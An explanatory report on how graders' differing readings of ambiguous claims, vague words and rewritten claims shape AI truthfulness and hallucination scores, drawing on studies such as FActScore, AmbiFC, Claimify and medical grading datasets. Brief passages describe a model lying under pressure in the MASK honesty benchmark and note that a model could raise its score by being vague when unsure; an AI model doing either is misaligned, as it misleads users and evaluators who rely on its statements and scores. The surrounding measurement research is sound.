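# How graders' readings of ambiguous claims affect measures of AI truthfulness

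## What does it mean for graders to read the same claim differently?

Researchers and AI companies measure a language model's truthfulness by asking it questions and having a grader check its answers. The grader is either a person or a second AI model, known as an LLM (large language model) judge. The grader labels each statement true or false, or chooses from a few more options, and the test score is an average of those labels. When a company reports that its new model "hallucinates" less than the old one, meaning that it states fewer falsehoods, it is usually relying on averages like this. Each label depends on the facts, but also on how the grader interprets the statement and the grading instructions. Two graders who know the same facts and work with equal care can therefore label the same sentence differently.

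### From question to score

For long answers, many evaluations follow the procedure that Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, applied to AI-written biographies. It runs like this:

1. The evaluator puts a question to the model and collects the answer. Answers that amount to "I don't know" drop out at this stage.
2. A person or an AI model splits the answer into claims, each a short sentence with one piece of information. Whole sentences are too coarse. ChatGPT's sentences held 4.4 pieces of information on average, and 40% of its sentences mixed supported and unsupported ones.
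3. A grader compares each claim with a reference, in this case Wikipedia, and labels it supported, not supported or irrelevant.
4. The evaluator computes the share of all the claims in an answer that the reference supports, and averages that share over the answers. Irrelevant claims stay in the total, so they lower the score just as unsupported ones do.

For a single answer $y$ the score is

$$f(y)=\frac{\text{claims in } y \text{ that the reference supports}}{\text{all claims in } y}$$

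ChatGPT scored 58% in 2023. The procedure has changed little since, though AI models now do most of the splitting and grading. For the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI had its o3 model list the factual claims in each answer, look them up on the web in batches of ten, and mark each one true, false or unsure. Tests with short answers skip the splitting and compare the whole answer with a stored reference answer.

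Suppose someone asks a model whether letting staff work from home is good for a company, and the answer splits into three claims: "Many firms adopted remote work in 2020", "Remote work usually raises productivity" and "Remote work cuts commuting." The first and third are easy to confirm, so the answer scores 100% if the grader accepts the second claim and 67% if not.

Min and colleagues anticipated this problem, and their definition assumes that whether the reference supports a claim is "undebatable", that all claims count equally, and that the reference does not contradict itself. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of the method, keeps all three assumptions. Min and colleagues chose biographies because they contain specific facts, such as dates and offices held. Even so, 5 of the 30 unsupported claims they examined from PerplexityAI, a model with web search, were subjective.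 The problem is worse outside biographies. *Stick to What You Know* (2026), which uses the same basic pipeline, reports that the original splitting method does badly on general requests because it often produces claims that no outside source could verify.

### Truthfulness and honesty

A model is truthful when what it says matches the facts, and honest when what it says matches what it believes. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) measure honesty separately from factual accuracy. They ask the model about a fact several times in neutral terms and treat a consistent answer as its belief. They also give it a prompt that pressures it to say something else. The statement made under pressure counts as a lie if it contradicts the belief, and the belief counts as inaccurate if it contradicts the facts.

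A model can fail at truthfulness or honesty alone. Suppose a model answers neutral questions by saying that home working lowers productivity, then writes "Remote work usually raises productivity" in a press statement for a firm that sells video-call software. It has lied, even if the sentence is true. A model that mistakenly believes the sentence has not lied by writing it. Across 27 models, accuracy rose with training compute (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty tended to fall (−0.60). Ren and colleagues reasonably complain that developers often present truthfulness scores as honesty scores.

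### One claim, two labels

In a hypothetical example, two graders assess the remote-work claim using the same data on ten firms that had their staff work from home. At seven of the firms, employees worked 10% more hours and produced 5% more per week. At the other three, hours stayed the same and output fell. Both graders accept all of these figures.

Grader A takes "productivity" to mean output per hour. That fell by about 4.5% at the seven firms (1.05 / 1.10 ≈ 0.955) and also fell at the other three, so A marks the claim false. Grader B takes "productivity" to mean weekly output per worker, which rose at seven of the ten firms. B thinks seven out of ten is "usually" and marks the claim true.

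Neither has made a factual mistake, and more evidence of the same kind would not bring them together. A third grader, C, could side with B about productivity and still hold that "usually" takes at least eight cases in ten. The possible labels are then:

| "Productivity" means | "Usually" means more than half | "Usually" means at least eight in ten |
|---|---|---|
| output per hour | false | false |
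| output per worker | true | false |

A and C both write "false", for unrelated reasons. Anyone who sees only the labels will count them as agreeing.

Real studies of remote work can also be graded differently depending on the reading, though less neatly. *Working from home may hurt productivity*, a summary from the labour-economics institute IZA, describes a study of one company's IT professionals. The study found that output held about level after the move home while hours rose by about 30%, so output per hour fell by about 20%. A would count that as evidence against the claim, and B would see no change, which doesn't support "raises" either. The Hill's *Remote employees work longer and harder, studies show* describes an older study of a Chinese travel agency that supports the claim on both readings: home workers' performance rose 13%, through longer shifts and slightly more output per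 hour. A study on the polling firm Gallup's site uses another reading, output per worker across the whole economy. In its model, that figure rises a little because people find jobs that suit them better, not because remote staff work more productively.

The evidence a grader consults can be ambiguous too. In the University of Essex's *Remote working means longer hours not higher efficiency* (2021), Friederike Mengel and Christoph Siemroth, who co-wrote the IT study, warn that employees who answer surveys "might conflate output and productivity". A grader who looks up such a survey finds a number for "productivity" but can't tell whether the respondents had output or productivity in mind.

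### Ambiguity and vagueness

"Productivity" and "usually" are unclear in different ways. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy*, call a task ambiguous when it gives too little information to identify a unique interpretation, and vague when it does not clearly indicate where to draw the line. Their definitions concern the instructions that graders follow, but they also apply to claims. "Productivity" is ambiguous because it can refer to at least two quantities, and one can rise while the other falls. "Usually" is vague because people know roughly what it means but not whether seven in ten is enough.

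In their example, graders must decide whether the statement "William is such a Cheesehead!" is derogatory. An American grader may think of a fan of the Green Bay Packers football team and answer no, while a Dutch grader may think of a slur from the Second World War and answer yes.

Some words are both ambiguous and vague. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) gives the example of "harmful", which could refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm. Even if a grader settles on emotional harm, it remains unclear how upset a person has to be. Similarly, a grader who takes "productivity" to mean output per hour must still decide whether ten minutes of email at 9 p.m. counts as work. The two problems need different fixes. An evaluator can remove an ambiguity by naming the intended meaning, but has to pick a cut-off to remove vagueness, and it is hard to defend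 a cut-off of eight in ten against someone who prefers seven.

The grading standard can be ambiguous even when the claim is perfectly clear. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, examine tests in which a grader compares an answer with a short reference answer and decides whether the model has hallucinated. That instruction has two readings. Write $R$ for the reference and $c$ for a claim in the answer:

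- **Reference faithfulness:** the answer is a hallucination if it contains any $c$ that $R$ does not support.
- **Factual correctness:** the answer is a hallucination only if it contains some $c$ that $R$ contradicts, or a specific factual claim that is untrue.

Suppose the question is who wrote *Pride and Prejudice* and the reference answer is "Jane Austen". "Jane Austen" passes and "Charlotte Brontë" fails whether graders check for factual correctness or for faithfulness to the reference. The answer "Jane Austen, who published it in 1813" is clear and entirely true, but the reference contains no date, so the answer passes for factual correctness and fails for faithfulness.

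### Interpretation drift

Interpretation drift is a difference in readings that changes the labels while the graded text stays the same. It comes in three forms.

**Between graders.** This is the case of A and B, or of the American and the Dutch grader.

**One grader's reading can change over time.** A person might read "productivity" as output per worker at the start of the week and, after grading forty answers about overtime, as output per hour by the end. AI graders can shift too. *QuantiBias* (2026), a study of bias rather than truthfulness, had a Gemini model grade the same 150 answers twice. Gemini first labelled 75 of them as endorsing a biased statement. The second time, it removed that label from 24 answers and added it to none. A Claude model that graded the same answers twice made the same decision on 95.3% of them. The probable cause of Gemini's shift was an update to the software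 the researchers used to access it, so this case resembles the next form.

**Between versions of a rubric or of an AI grader.** In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had older and newer versions of three AI graders score the same set of machine-learning research proposals. The newer Qwen model was more lenient than its predecessor by about a third of a standard deviation. The newer Mistral model gave 93% of the proposals the same score, and when Zhang and Yang picked the top 30%, 59% of the selection changed. Evaluators also change graders on purpose. In the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), OpenAI notes that it had made the grader for a multilingual test stricter, and that an older model in the same table would score around 3% lower under the new grader. The table still shows the older model's original scores. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI includes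 a general warning with its safety tests against comparing scores directly with those from earlier cards, because graders and policies change.

A grader can change a label without reading the claim differently. The newer Mistral model still wrote a specific assessment of each proposal before giving nearly all of them the same number, which looks more like a broken scale than a new interpretation. Human graders also get tired and click the wrong box. Such a slip should disappear when the grader takes a careful second look, while a difference in reading should remain until someone specifies which meaning to use. A falling score may also mean either that the model got worse or that the grader changed. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) separates the two with a fixed set of items that people have already labelled. The AI grader keeps re-scoring them, and because the items never change, only a change in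 the grader can shift their scores.

Researchers have no single name for graders reading the same claim differently. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, use "rating indeterminacy" for cases where a grader could reasonably give an item more than one rating. An earlier version of that paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), separates real differences of interpretation from lapses of attention and from the effect of forcing a grader to choose one label when two seem reasonable. Valjakka and colleagues use "criterion mismatch" for cases where a grader applies one standard and the test intends another. "Criteria drift" refers to graders revising their standard as they work through the material. Rating indeterminacy makes it possible for readings to differ, and criterion mismatch and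 criteria drift are particular ways this happens.

### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of claims that two graders label the same way. It makes graders look more reliable than they are when one label is much more common than the other. If nearly every claim is true, two graders who almost always write "true" will almost always agree, even if they can't recognise a falsehood.

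Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Let $p_o$ be the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement to expect if each grader handed out labels at random, at his or her own usual rates. Then

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. Take 100 claims, of which each grader marks 5 false, with only 1 in common:

| | B: true | B: false |
|---|---|---|
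| **A: true** | 91 | 4 |
| **A: false** | 4 | 1 |

The graders agree on 92 of the 100 claims, so $p_o = 0.92$. By chance, both would write "true" with probability 0.95 × 0.95 and "false" with probability 0.05 × 0.05, so $p_e = 0.9025 + 0.0025 = 0.905$. Kappa is 0.015 / 0.095, or about 0.16. Percent agreement is high even though the graders marked nine claims false between them and agreed on only one of those. If each had still marked five claims false but they had none in common, percent agreement would be 90%.

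Statisticians call this combination of high agreement and low kappa the kappa paradox, and some consider it a defect of the measure. For truthfulness tests, kappa seems more useful than the agreement rate because the tests are meant to find false claims. But when falsehoods are rare, a kappa calculated from 100 claims depends heavily on a handful of them. If the graders had agreed on two false claims instead of one, kappa would be 0.37.

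Errors were common in the study by Valjakka and colleagues, where two people independently labelled 300 answers as hallucinated or not, with a kappa of 0.81. The main annotator found hallucinations in about 45% of the full set of 900 answers. If both people used the label at about that rate, chance agreement was around 50% and raw agreement around 90%. That is slightly below the 92% in the worked example, but kappa is five times as high.

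Krippendorff's alpha applies the same idea to disagreement: $\alpha = 1 - D_o/D_e$, where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. It estimates $D_e$ from all the graders' labels pooled together. It works with any number of graders and with missing labels, and it can count small differences on a rating scale as less serious than large ones. On the 100 claims above, alpha is also about 0.16, so it has the same problem with rare labels.

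None of these measures can show that graders are right. Ten graders who all read "productivity" as output per hour can agree perfectly that a sentence is false, even if its author meant output per worker and the sentence is true on that reading. Guerdan and colleagues describe a rule that tells graders to call a comment derogatory whenever it contains a word from a fixed list. Graders can apply this rule consistently and still produce bad labels if the list is bad.

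Disagreement also doesn't show which grader is wrong. When OpenAI had people check claims that an AI grader had extracted from ChatGPT answers, the people and the grader agreed on 75% of them. OpenAI reviewed the disagreements by hand and concluded that the grader tended to catch more real errors than the people did. Some of the other 25% may also be claims like the one about remote work, where neither side missed anything.

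## Which claims do human graders read differently?

The remote-work claim is an invented example, but researchers have collected thousands of claims that graders labeled differently. Usually the claim or its evidence leaves out a detail that decides the label, and each grader fills it in. The table shows six kinds of gap.

| What is unsettled | Claim | Reason to accept it | Reason to reject it |
|---|---|---|---|
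| Missing context | The legal drinking age is 18. | True in the UK | False in the US |
| Several word senses | India is larger than China. | It has more people | It has less land |
| Vague degree | Sweet Italian sausage is the same as mild. | The only difference is some basil | That is still a difference |
| Implied cause | The customer chose the plan for its comprehensive coverage. | The customer was happy with the coverage | The customer seems to be moving, a likelier reason |
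| Attributed feeling | The customer was frustrated. | The customer was "concerned" about a missing card | Concern isn't frustration |
| Evidence that only hints | Paddy Power apologizes for a tweet. | A spokesperson said "no offense was meant" | The spokesperson called it a joke and never said sorry |

The examples about drinking and sausages come from *Evidence-based Verification for Real World Information Needs* (Thorne, Glockner and colleagues, 2021). The India sentence comes from the instructions for graders in *VeriTrail* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025). The two claims about customers come from *FECT* (Shin, Matharu and colleagues, 2025). The claim about Paddy Power, a betting company, comes from *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025), which sorts ambiguous cases into contextual, linguistic, knowledge-level and numerical ones.

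Graders' background knowledge also affects how they judge a claim. In another of Seo and colleagues' cases, a grader has to realise that the "Red Devils" and "United" are both Manchester United. Someone who doesn't follow football may find no support for a claim that a fan accepts at once.

### Search questions checked against Wikipedia

AmbiFC is the founding dataset on this subject. Thorne and colleagues released its first version in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so its claims come from web searches and not from AI answers. Crowdworkers rewrote yes-or-no search questions as statements. The sausage claim in the table, for example, was originally "Is sweet Italian sausage the same as mild?"

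Other crowdworkers read the relevant Wikipedia article one passage at a time and judged whether each passage supported the claim, refuted it or did neither ("neutral"). They were told to ignore anything else they knew. Two people read each passage, and three more read it if the first two found evidence, so each passage has up to five labels. The dataset covers nearly 11,000 claims.

| Graders' labels | Passages |
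|---|---|
| All the same | 63,201 |
| Split between supported and neutral | 20,366 |
| Split between refuted and neutral | 10,778 |
| Split between supported and refuted | 6,248 |

The figure for full agreement is inflated because two people are more likely to agree than five, and nobody else read a passage when the first two people both found nothing in it.

About 83% of the splits involve neutral, mostly because neutral is such a common label. It was the final label for 62% of passages, compared with 26% for supported and 12% for refuted. If pairs of graders had chosen labels at random in those proportions, about 88% of their splits would have involved neutral. Neutral is also close in meaning to both of the other labels. A grader who is a little more generous about what a passage implies might choose "supported" instead of "neutral". For one grader to choose "supported" and another "refuted",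 they have to read the claim or the evidence in opposite ways, or one of them has to make a mistake. The 6,248 splits between supported and refuted are therefore more surprising than the splits involving neutral.

Many truthfulness scores depend only on whether the evidence supports a claim. A split between refuted and neutral doesn't affect such a score, since both labels count against the model. The other two kinds of split do affect it, and they account for 71% of all splits.

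Carelessness doesn't seem to explain much of the disagreement. Thorne and colleagues reviewed about 12,500 of the grading tasks by hand and found that graders broke the guidelines in 3.2% of them, even though the review concentrated on the graders who made the most errors. Agreement was still low, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two graders) of 0.36. Kappa was 0.52 for the introductions of articles and lower for later passages, where relevant information is sparser.

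Even if graders agreed about every passage, some claims would remain unsettled. About 15% of the claims were supported by one passage and refuted by another, typically because the answer depends on the place or the date, as with the drinking age.

In 2021, Thorne and colleagues used an algorithm to reduce the graders' labels to one per passage. Glockner and colleagues published the final version in 2024 as *AmbiFC*. They kept the disagreement and trained models on soft labels, which record the share of graders who chose each option. The best system learned these shares both for picking out evidence sentences and for the verdict. Disagreement was strongly associated with underspecified claims and with reasoning about probabilities, and models trained on ambiguous cases did better on claims with those features. This suggests that the disagreement was not mostly noise.

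### Causes and feelings in call transcripts

The relevant fact is often explicit in a Wikipedia article, but call-centre managers want to know why a customer did something or how the customer felt, which is rarely explicit in a transcript of a phone call. Cresta, which makes AI software for call centres, has a tool that answers questions such as "Why did the customer choose the plan?" with a one-sentence claim about each conversation. When Shin and colleagues at Cresta had two people label such claims as factual or non-factual without guidance, their agreement (kappa) was 0.28.

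They then wrote a guideline that takes graders through a claim piece by piece:

1. Find explicit mentions of the concrete things in the claim, such as a plan or a dentist.
2. Find explicit or implicit evidence for the words that describe them, such as "specific".
3. Find evidence for words that interpret the whole conversation, such as "frustration" or "chose".
4. Check the relation between the parts, for example whether the dentist really was the reason for choosing the plan.

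A claim passes only if every piece of it passes. With the guideline, kappa rose to 0.58. The graders also discussed their disagreements but remained divided on two groups of claims: 31 about customers' sentiment and 53 about relations between things, such as causes. Shin and colleagues excluded these 84 claims from their benchmark, kept 410 others, and reported a final kappa of 0.82.

That last improvement is hard to attribute to better grading, because removing disputed claims automatically raises agreement. The removed claims, roughly one in six, were about feelings and reasons, which are much of what the tool is for.

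Graders sometimes agree about a customer's feelings. In one conversation, the customer hears that a plan covers a certain doctor and replies "That's great news!", and the graders agreed that this showed satisfaction. They disagreed about whether a customer was frustrated in another conversation, where the customer said only "I'm concerned". Agreement seems to depend on whether graders can point to a line in the transcript that supports the claim. The benchmark's conversations are synthetic imitations of real calls, so the exact proportions may not carry over to real ones.

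### Claims that graders are unsure about

Graders can often tell when a claim is doubtful, and they agree less on those claims. For *VeriTrail*, Metropolitansky and Larson had four hired graders and one of the two researchers check 560 claims from AI-written answers about the news against the original articles. Each grader could mark a label as uncertain. Agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.49 overall, 0.68 on the 56% of claims where no grader was uncertain, and 0.38 on the rest. Metropolitansky and Larson note a similar gap in AmbiFC, where alpha was 0.55 for high-certainty cases and 0.21 for low-certainty ones.

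However, the uncertainty mark misses a lot of disagreement, because even graders who all felt sure had an alpha of only 0.68. A grader who takes "larger" to mean "more populous" may never think of land area.

The graders also had a label for conflicting evidence, which their instructions extended to claims that are true on one reading and false on another. It made up only 1.6% of their labels, perhaps partly because the instructions reserved it for cases where support and refutation seemed about equally likely. Graders who merely doubted whether the evidence was strong enough were told to choose one label and mark it as uncertain. In AmbiFC, the same doubt produces many of the splits between neutral and another label.

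Metropolitansky and Larson reviewed the claims the graders disagreed on. They attributed some disagreements to mistakes and others to reasonable differences in reading the claim or the evidence, but they don't report how many there were of each.

### How cutting up an answer creates ambiguity

Sometimes a model's answer is clear but becomes ambiguous when the evaluator splits it into claims. Seo and colleagues found the statement "This is not considered overpopulation" in an existing benchmark. If the sentence before it gave the number of deer in a national park, anyone reading the whole answer would know what "this" meant. A grader who sees only the claim has to guess, and may guess differently from the next grader or give up and mark the claim unsupported.

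Seo and colleagues had an AI model read statements from 14 fact-checking benchmarks without their context. It rejected about 42% as ambiguous or unverifiable, including "Employees have 52 days to accept," which leaves out who the employees are and what they would be accepting. The model rejected 85 of 100 sampled statements from one benchmark and 6 of 100 from another.

The 42% figure probably overstates the problem. The model was told to reject any statement it was unsure about, and it also rejected plain opinions. Graders using these benchmarks also have a source document, which may well make clear who the employees are. But an evaluator who sends only the claims to a search engine doesn't have that document.

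People don't fully agree on which sentences contain a factual claim. In *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025), three people sorted 6,490 sentences from Microsoft Copilot's answers by whether they contained one. Their agreement (alpha) was only 0.44 when they first practised, but after they had discussed their disagreements it reached 0.72 in the last round. A truthfulness score divides by the number of claims, so these decisions affect it.

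### Rewriting a claim so that it stands alone

The usual repair is to put the missing context back into the claim, which researchers call decontextualization. Metropolitansky and Larson illustrate it with an invented case:

1. An answer reports that on Jane Doe's podcast about electric vehicles, Doe's free-market views clashed with John Smith's support for government regulations.
2. The evaluator extracts the claim "John Smith supports government regulations."
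3. A grader looks this up, finds that Smith has opposed regulation of AI and healthcare, and marks the claim false.
4. With its context restored, the claim becomes "On Jane Doe's podcast about electric vehicles, John Smith supported government regulations." Smith's views on healthcare no longer matter, and a grader who finds the episode marks the claim true.

The short version is a complete sentence with a named subject, so a grader would see no sign of a problem, whereas "This is not considered overpopulation" obviously fails to say what "this" is.

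Metropolitansky and Larson built Claimify, a system in which an AI model does the rewriting. It takes each sentence of the answer, together with the surrounding text and the user's question, and removes whatever nobody could verify. It then looks for two kinds of ambiguity. One is unclear reference, as in "They will update the policy next year." The other is unclear sentence structure. For example, the claim that AI has advanced "renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B" could mean that it advanced both fields at both companies, or one field at each.

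Claimify resolves an ambiguity only if a group of readers would probably agree on the answer. Suppose a sentence says that Company A and Company B have advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture. If the context shows that Company A makes solar panels and Company B cuts farms' water use, Claimify matches each company to one field. If the context only calls both companies "environmental pioneers", Claimify drops the whole sentence. It then splits the remaining sentences into claims and puts inferred context in brackets, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]." The brackets are a sensible precaution because they show a grader which words weren't in the model's answer.

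The claim "Remote work usually raises productivity" has a word-sense problem that neither kind of ambiguity covers. The sentence already stands alone, but graders still don't know which sense of "productivity" is meant.

Metropolitansky and Larson argue that missing context matters only if it would change the verdict. They tested this by having an AI model write the fullest possible version of each claim, searching for evidence on the short and full versions separately, and comparing the two verdicts. With Google as the search engine, the verdicts differed for 11.5% of Claimify's claims and for 12% to 13% of those from three other methods. Some of these differences may be noise from the searches or the AI grader.

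In another 7.9% of Claimify's cases, both versions passed, but the evidence for the short one didn't support the full one. Metropolitansky and Larson give the hypothetical example of a sentence that calls Stephen Miller the architect of Donald Trump's immigration policies. If it were shortened to "Miller has been described as an architect", it could pass because of a web page about a John Miller who designs buildings.

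### What rewriting can get wrong

A rewritten claim can include too little context or too much. *Molecular Facts* (Gunjal and Durrett, 2024) discusses the claim that "she" won a medal at the 1986 European Athletics Championships. Replacing "she" with "Ann Jansson" isn't enough, because evidence about another person of that name could make the claim look true. "Ann Jansson, the Swedish footballer" identifies her. Adding her date of birth and club would also identify her, but a grader would then have to confirm those details, and most articles about her won't mention them.

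Gunjal and Durrett's solution is the "molecular fact", a claim that stands alone and adds as little as possible. Let $M$ be the set of rewrites that identify everything the claim needs, and $E(m)$ the set of documents that fully support a rewrite $m$. The best rewrite is the one that the most documents support:

$$m^*=\arg\max_{m\in M}|E(m)|$$

Nobody can count all those documents in practice, so this works as a guide to choosing details: prefer the ones that most sources mention.

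Some claims need added context. For example, "All taxes must be paid by April 15" needs "In the US". But added details can also lead graders to reject correct claims. Suppose "The album was released in 2018" is rewritten to say that the *compilation* album "Blackpink in Your Area" was released in 2018. A grader whose source confirms the date but doesn't mention a compilation has to reject the rewritten claim.

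To measure how many claims could fail because of a detail added in rewriting, Gunjal and Durrett generated articles that supported every fact in an answer except one of the added details. The share of claims that failed because of an unnecessary addition ranged from 1.7% with a cautious rewriting prompt to 9.6% with a simple one. Because they created the gaps in the evidence on purpose, these figures measure how many claims are vulnerable, not how often real claims fail. A single biography can contain dozens of claims, so even a low rate could leave it with a vulnerable one.

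They also tried several rewriting methods on 726 claims from AI-written biographies of people who share a name with someone else. An automatic checker had to give the same label as human graders and, for supported claims, find the support on the right person's page. The researchers then inspected 25 rewrites from each method by hand.

| Rewriting method | Right amount of context | Too much | Still ambiguous | Checker's accuracy |
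|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 68.7% |
| Simple prompt | 16% | 56% | 28% | 76.2% |
| Prompt from SAFE, an earlier fact-checking system | 24% | 0% | 76% | 73.4% |
| Molecular facts | 52% | 24% | 24% | 74.7% |

All three methods help, and the simple prompt has the highest accuracy even though it adds too much in more than half of cases. Molecular facts get the balance right most often, but with 25 claims, a single claim changes the result by four percentage points. The checker missed most of the claims that people had labelled unsupported, catching 22% without rewriting and 39% with molecular facts.

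Rewriting can also attach a claim to the wrong person. Metropolitansky and Larson object that the molecular method forces the AI model to settle on one person and to rely on its own memory, which may be wrong. The point about memory seems a little overstated. The model uses its memory to decide whether a name is ambiguous and what kind of detail would help, but it is instructed to take the detail itself from the answer.

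However, the answer itself may mix up two people. Some of the biographies start out about one person and switch partway to someone else with the same name. In a test with an older model, GPT-3.5, Gunjal and Durrett found that every method lost accuracy at the switch, and that the two basic rewriting prompts did worse there than no rewriting.

To avoid guessing, Claimify drops any sentence whose ambiguity it can't resolve, including the parts that are clear. Dropping ambiguous claims also affects the score. Suppose an answer yields ten claims, and the evidence supports seven but the other three are too ambiguous to check. If graders mark those three unsupported, the answer scores 70%. If the evaluator drops them, it scores 100%, so a model could raise its score by being vague whenever it is unsure of the facts.

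## When human graders disagree about a fact, is one of them wrong?

When two graders disagree, sometimes one of them is wrong because they missed a fact or misapplied a rule. But both may have worked carefully and read the claim differently. Correcting a mistake makes the score more accurate, while overruling a reasonable reading only replaces one grader's interpretation with another's.

### Telling a mistake from a reading

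Four kinds of evidence can help:

| Evidence | If it was a mistake | If it was a different reading |
|---|---|---|
| The same grader labels the claim again weeks later | The label often changes | The label stays the same |
| The grader writes down a reason | The reason gets a fact or a rule wrong | The reason makes sense on that reading |
| The grader reviews the reason later | The grader withdraws it | The grader stands by it |
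| The grader sees new evidence | The label changes | The label stays until someone specifies the meaning |

Repeat grading and new evidence can help separate errors from differences of reading, but neither is conclusive. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical grader who marks "Venus is closer to the Sun than Earth" true the first time and false the second. Repeat grading exposes this slip. Another hypothetical grader, who knows little medicine, marks "Vitamin D deficiency can increase the risk of bone fractures" false both times. This label is wrong, but it is as stable as a difference of reading would be, so repeat grading can't tell the two apart. Statistical models that estimate each grader's error rate have the same difficulty. New evidence would probably change this grader's mind, but a persuasive false argument can also make a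 grader give up a correct label.

Repeat grading is also rare. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed a test in which physicians judge whether chatbot answers meet set criteria. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Differences in general strictness explain little of this, since the physician's identity accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in labels. But no physician graded the same case twice, so nobody knows how much of the remaining variation comes from slips. The share could be large, because Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists examined the same biopsies twice and, for one borderline diagnosis, agreed with themselves only 53% of the time.

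Physicians split on 28% of cases where the question lacked context or had ambiguous wording, compared with 13% of cases without these problems. The rate was also 13% where the medicine itself was uncertain. Unclear questions therefore seem to cause more disagreement than gaps in medical knowledge, although question clarity explains only about 3% of the variation.

Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VariErr NLI*, combined written reasons with a later review. Their annotators read a source sentence and decided whether a second sentence followed from it, contradicted it or did neither, which is similar to checking a claim against a document. The procedure was:

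1. Four annotators labelled 500 pairs of sentences and wrote a one-sentence reason for each label. They could give a pair more than one label.
2. At least a month later, the same four people judged all 1,933 reasons, including their own, without seeing who had written them.
3. A label counted as an error if none of the people who had chosen it still accepted their own reason.

According to the source in one pair, a newspaper's price for preprints might be as low as 5 or 6 cents. The claim is that preprints can cost as much as $5. Two annotators chose "neither", because the source doesn't give a maximum price. Another chose "contradiction", because the source gives the price in cents, not dollars. That annotator later rejected this reason, so the label counted as an error, but two of the other three annotators accepted the reason.

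Annotators withdrew 11% of their reasons. Removing those raised agreement (alpha) from 0.35 to 0.50 and lowered the average number of different labels per pair from about 1.8 to 1.5. So mistakes caused some of the disagreement, but much of it remained. Weber-Genzel and colleagues had picked pairs that earlier annotators disagreed on, so the proportions may not be typical.

Chew and colleagues reanalysed these data. On pairs they classed as ambiguous, the odds that a label departed from the consensus were nine times as high as on other pairs, but the odds that annotators later rejected their own reason were about a third lower. This fits the idea that people disagree about ambiguous items because they read them differently. The ninefold figure is probably inflated, because the annotators' own labels determined which pairs counted as ambiguous. Chew and colleagues warn that stable disagreement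 doesn't prove both sides are right. For example, specialists may consistently disagree with novices.

### What the first graders missed in medical answers

Graders can easily miss a mistake in the middle of a long, mostly correct answer. Cecil and Freedman (2026) measured how often this happens in *Beyond Majority Vote*. Their dataset, MDHJudgments, contains 541 chatbot answers to medical questions, mainly about cystic fibrosis and childhood infections. They had prompted the chatbot to include an error in 140 of the answers.

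The twenty first-pass graders were AI researchers, students training for medical professions, and medical professionals. They rated each answer as a whole and then section by section, a section being roughly a paragraph or a list item. Agreement was very low, with an alpha of 0.16 for whole answers and 0.15 for sections. At least two graders read each of 1,741 sections that contained claims. They disagreed on 402 of these and agreed on the other 1,339. Of the sections they agreed on, they found an error in only six.

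Cecil and Freedman then sent 834 sections for adjudication:

| Why the section went to adjudication | Sections |
|---|---|
| First-pass graders disagreed | 402 |
| Only GPT-5, acting as an AI grader, flagged an error | 389 |
| The chatbot was told to include an error and nobody found one | 35 |
| First-pass graders flagged an error and GPT-5 did not | 8 |

General practitioners reviewed all 834 sections using what they already knew, and trained fact-checkers separately reviewed them by searching for published sources. The practitioners confirmed errors in 692 sections and the fact-checkers in 596. By either group's verdicts, an individual first-pass grader had caught only about 20% of the errors. Among the first-pass graders, the medical professionals did worst, catching 12% of the errors that the practitioners confirmed, while the AI researchers caught 37%. This comparison is rough because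 the groups graded different sections, but the researchers and students, unlike the professionals, had to find at least one source for each answer.

Many of the missed errors were simply mistakes by the graders. One answer lists both Crohn's disease and ulcerative colitis as causes of greasy stools. A practitioner saw nothing wrong with this at first, but wrote "I was initially wrong" after reading GPT-5's comment that ulcerative colitis affects only the colon and typically doesn't cause them.

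In other cases, the first-pass graders may have followed their instructions. Their guidelines excluded checking references from the task, but the practitioners were told to count a non-existent publication as a minor error. About a fifth of the sections with confirmed errors had received a comment about citations. Some of these sections contained other errors too, but where the citation was the only problem, the first-pass grader hadn't missed anything the task required.

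The adjudicators' verdicts weren't independent either. Cecil and Freedman told them from the start that some reviewers had noticed problems with the excerpt. In 65% of their judgements, the practitioners found an error before seeing any comments. Another 20% changed to "error" after the practitioner read the comments. Cecil and Freedman asked for this second verdict only from practitioners who hadn't already found an error, so it could add errors but not remove them. They also told these practitioners to assume that the comments were correct, and they acknowledge that a compelling but incorrect comment could mislead an adjudicator. Still, most of the errors didn't depend on the comments.

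MedExpert, an older dataset of medical chatbot answers, showed a similar pattern. GPT-5 flagged errors that the original annotators hadn't marked, and practitioners confirmed 78% of the ones they reviewed. Some of these were arguably outside the scope of the original task, such as a claim about the use of stirrups during amniocentesis.

### Low alpha and the disagreement that remained

An alpha of 0.15 makes it sound as if the graders were almost guessing, yet pairs of first-pass graders gave the same label 85% of the time. Some sections also had two adjudicators of the same type, which allows a comparison:

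| | Both "error" | Both "no error" | Split | Agreement | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-pass graders | 313 | 10,859 | 2,045 | 85% | 0.15 |
| General practitioners | 90 | 2 | 22 | 81% | 0.05 |
| Fact-checkers | 118 | 19 | 66 | 67% | 0.15 |

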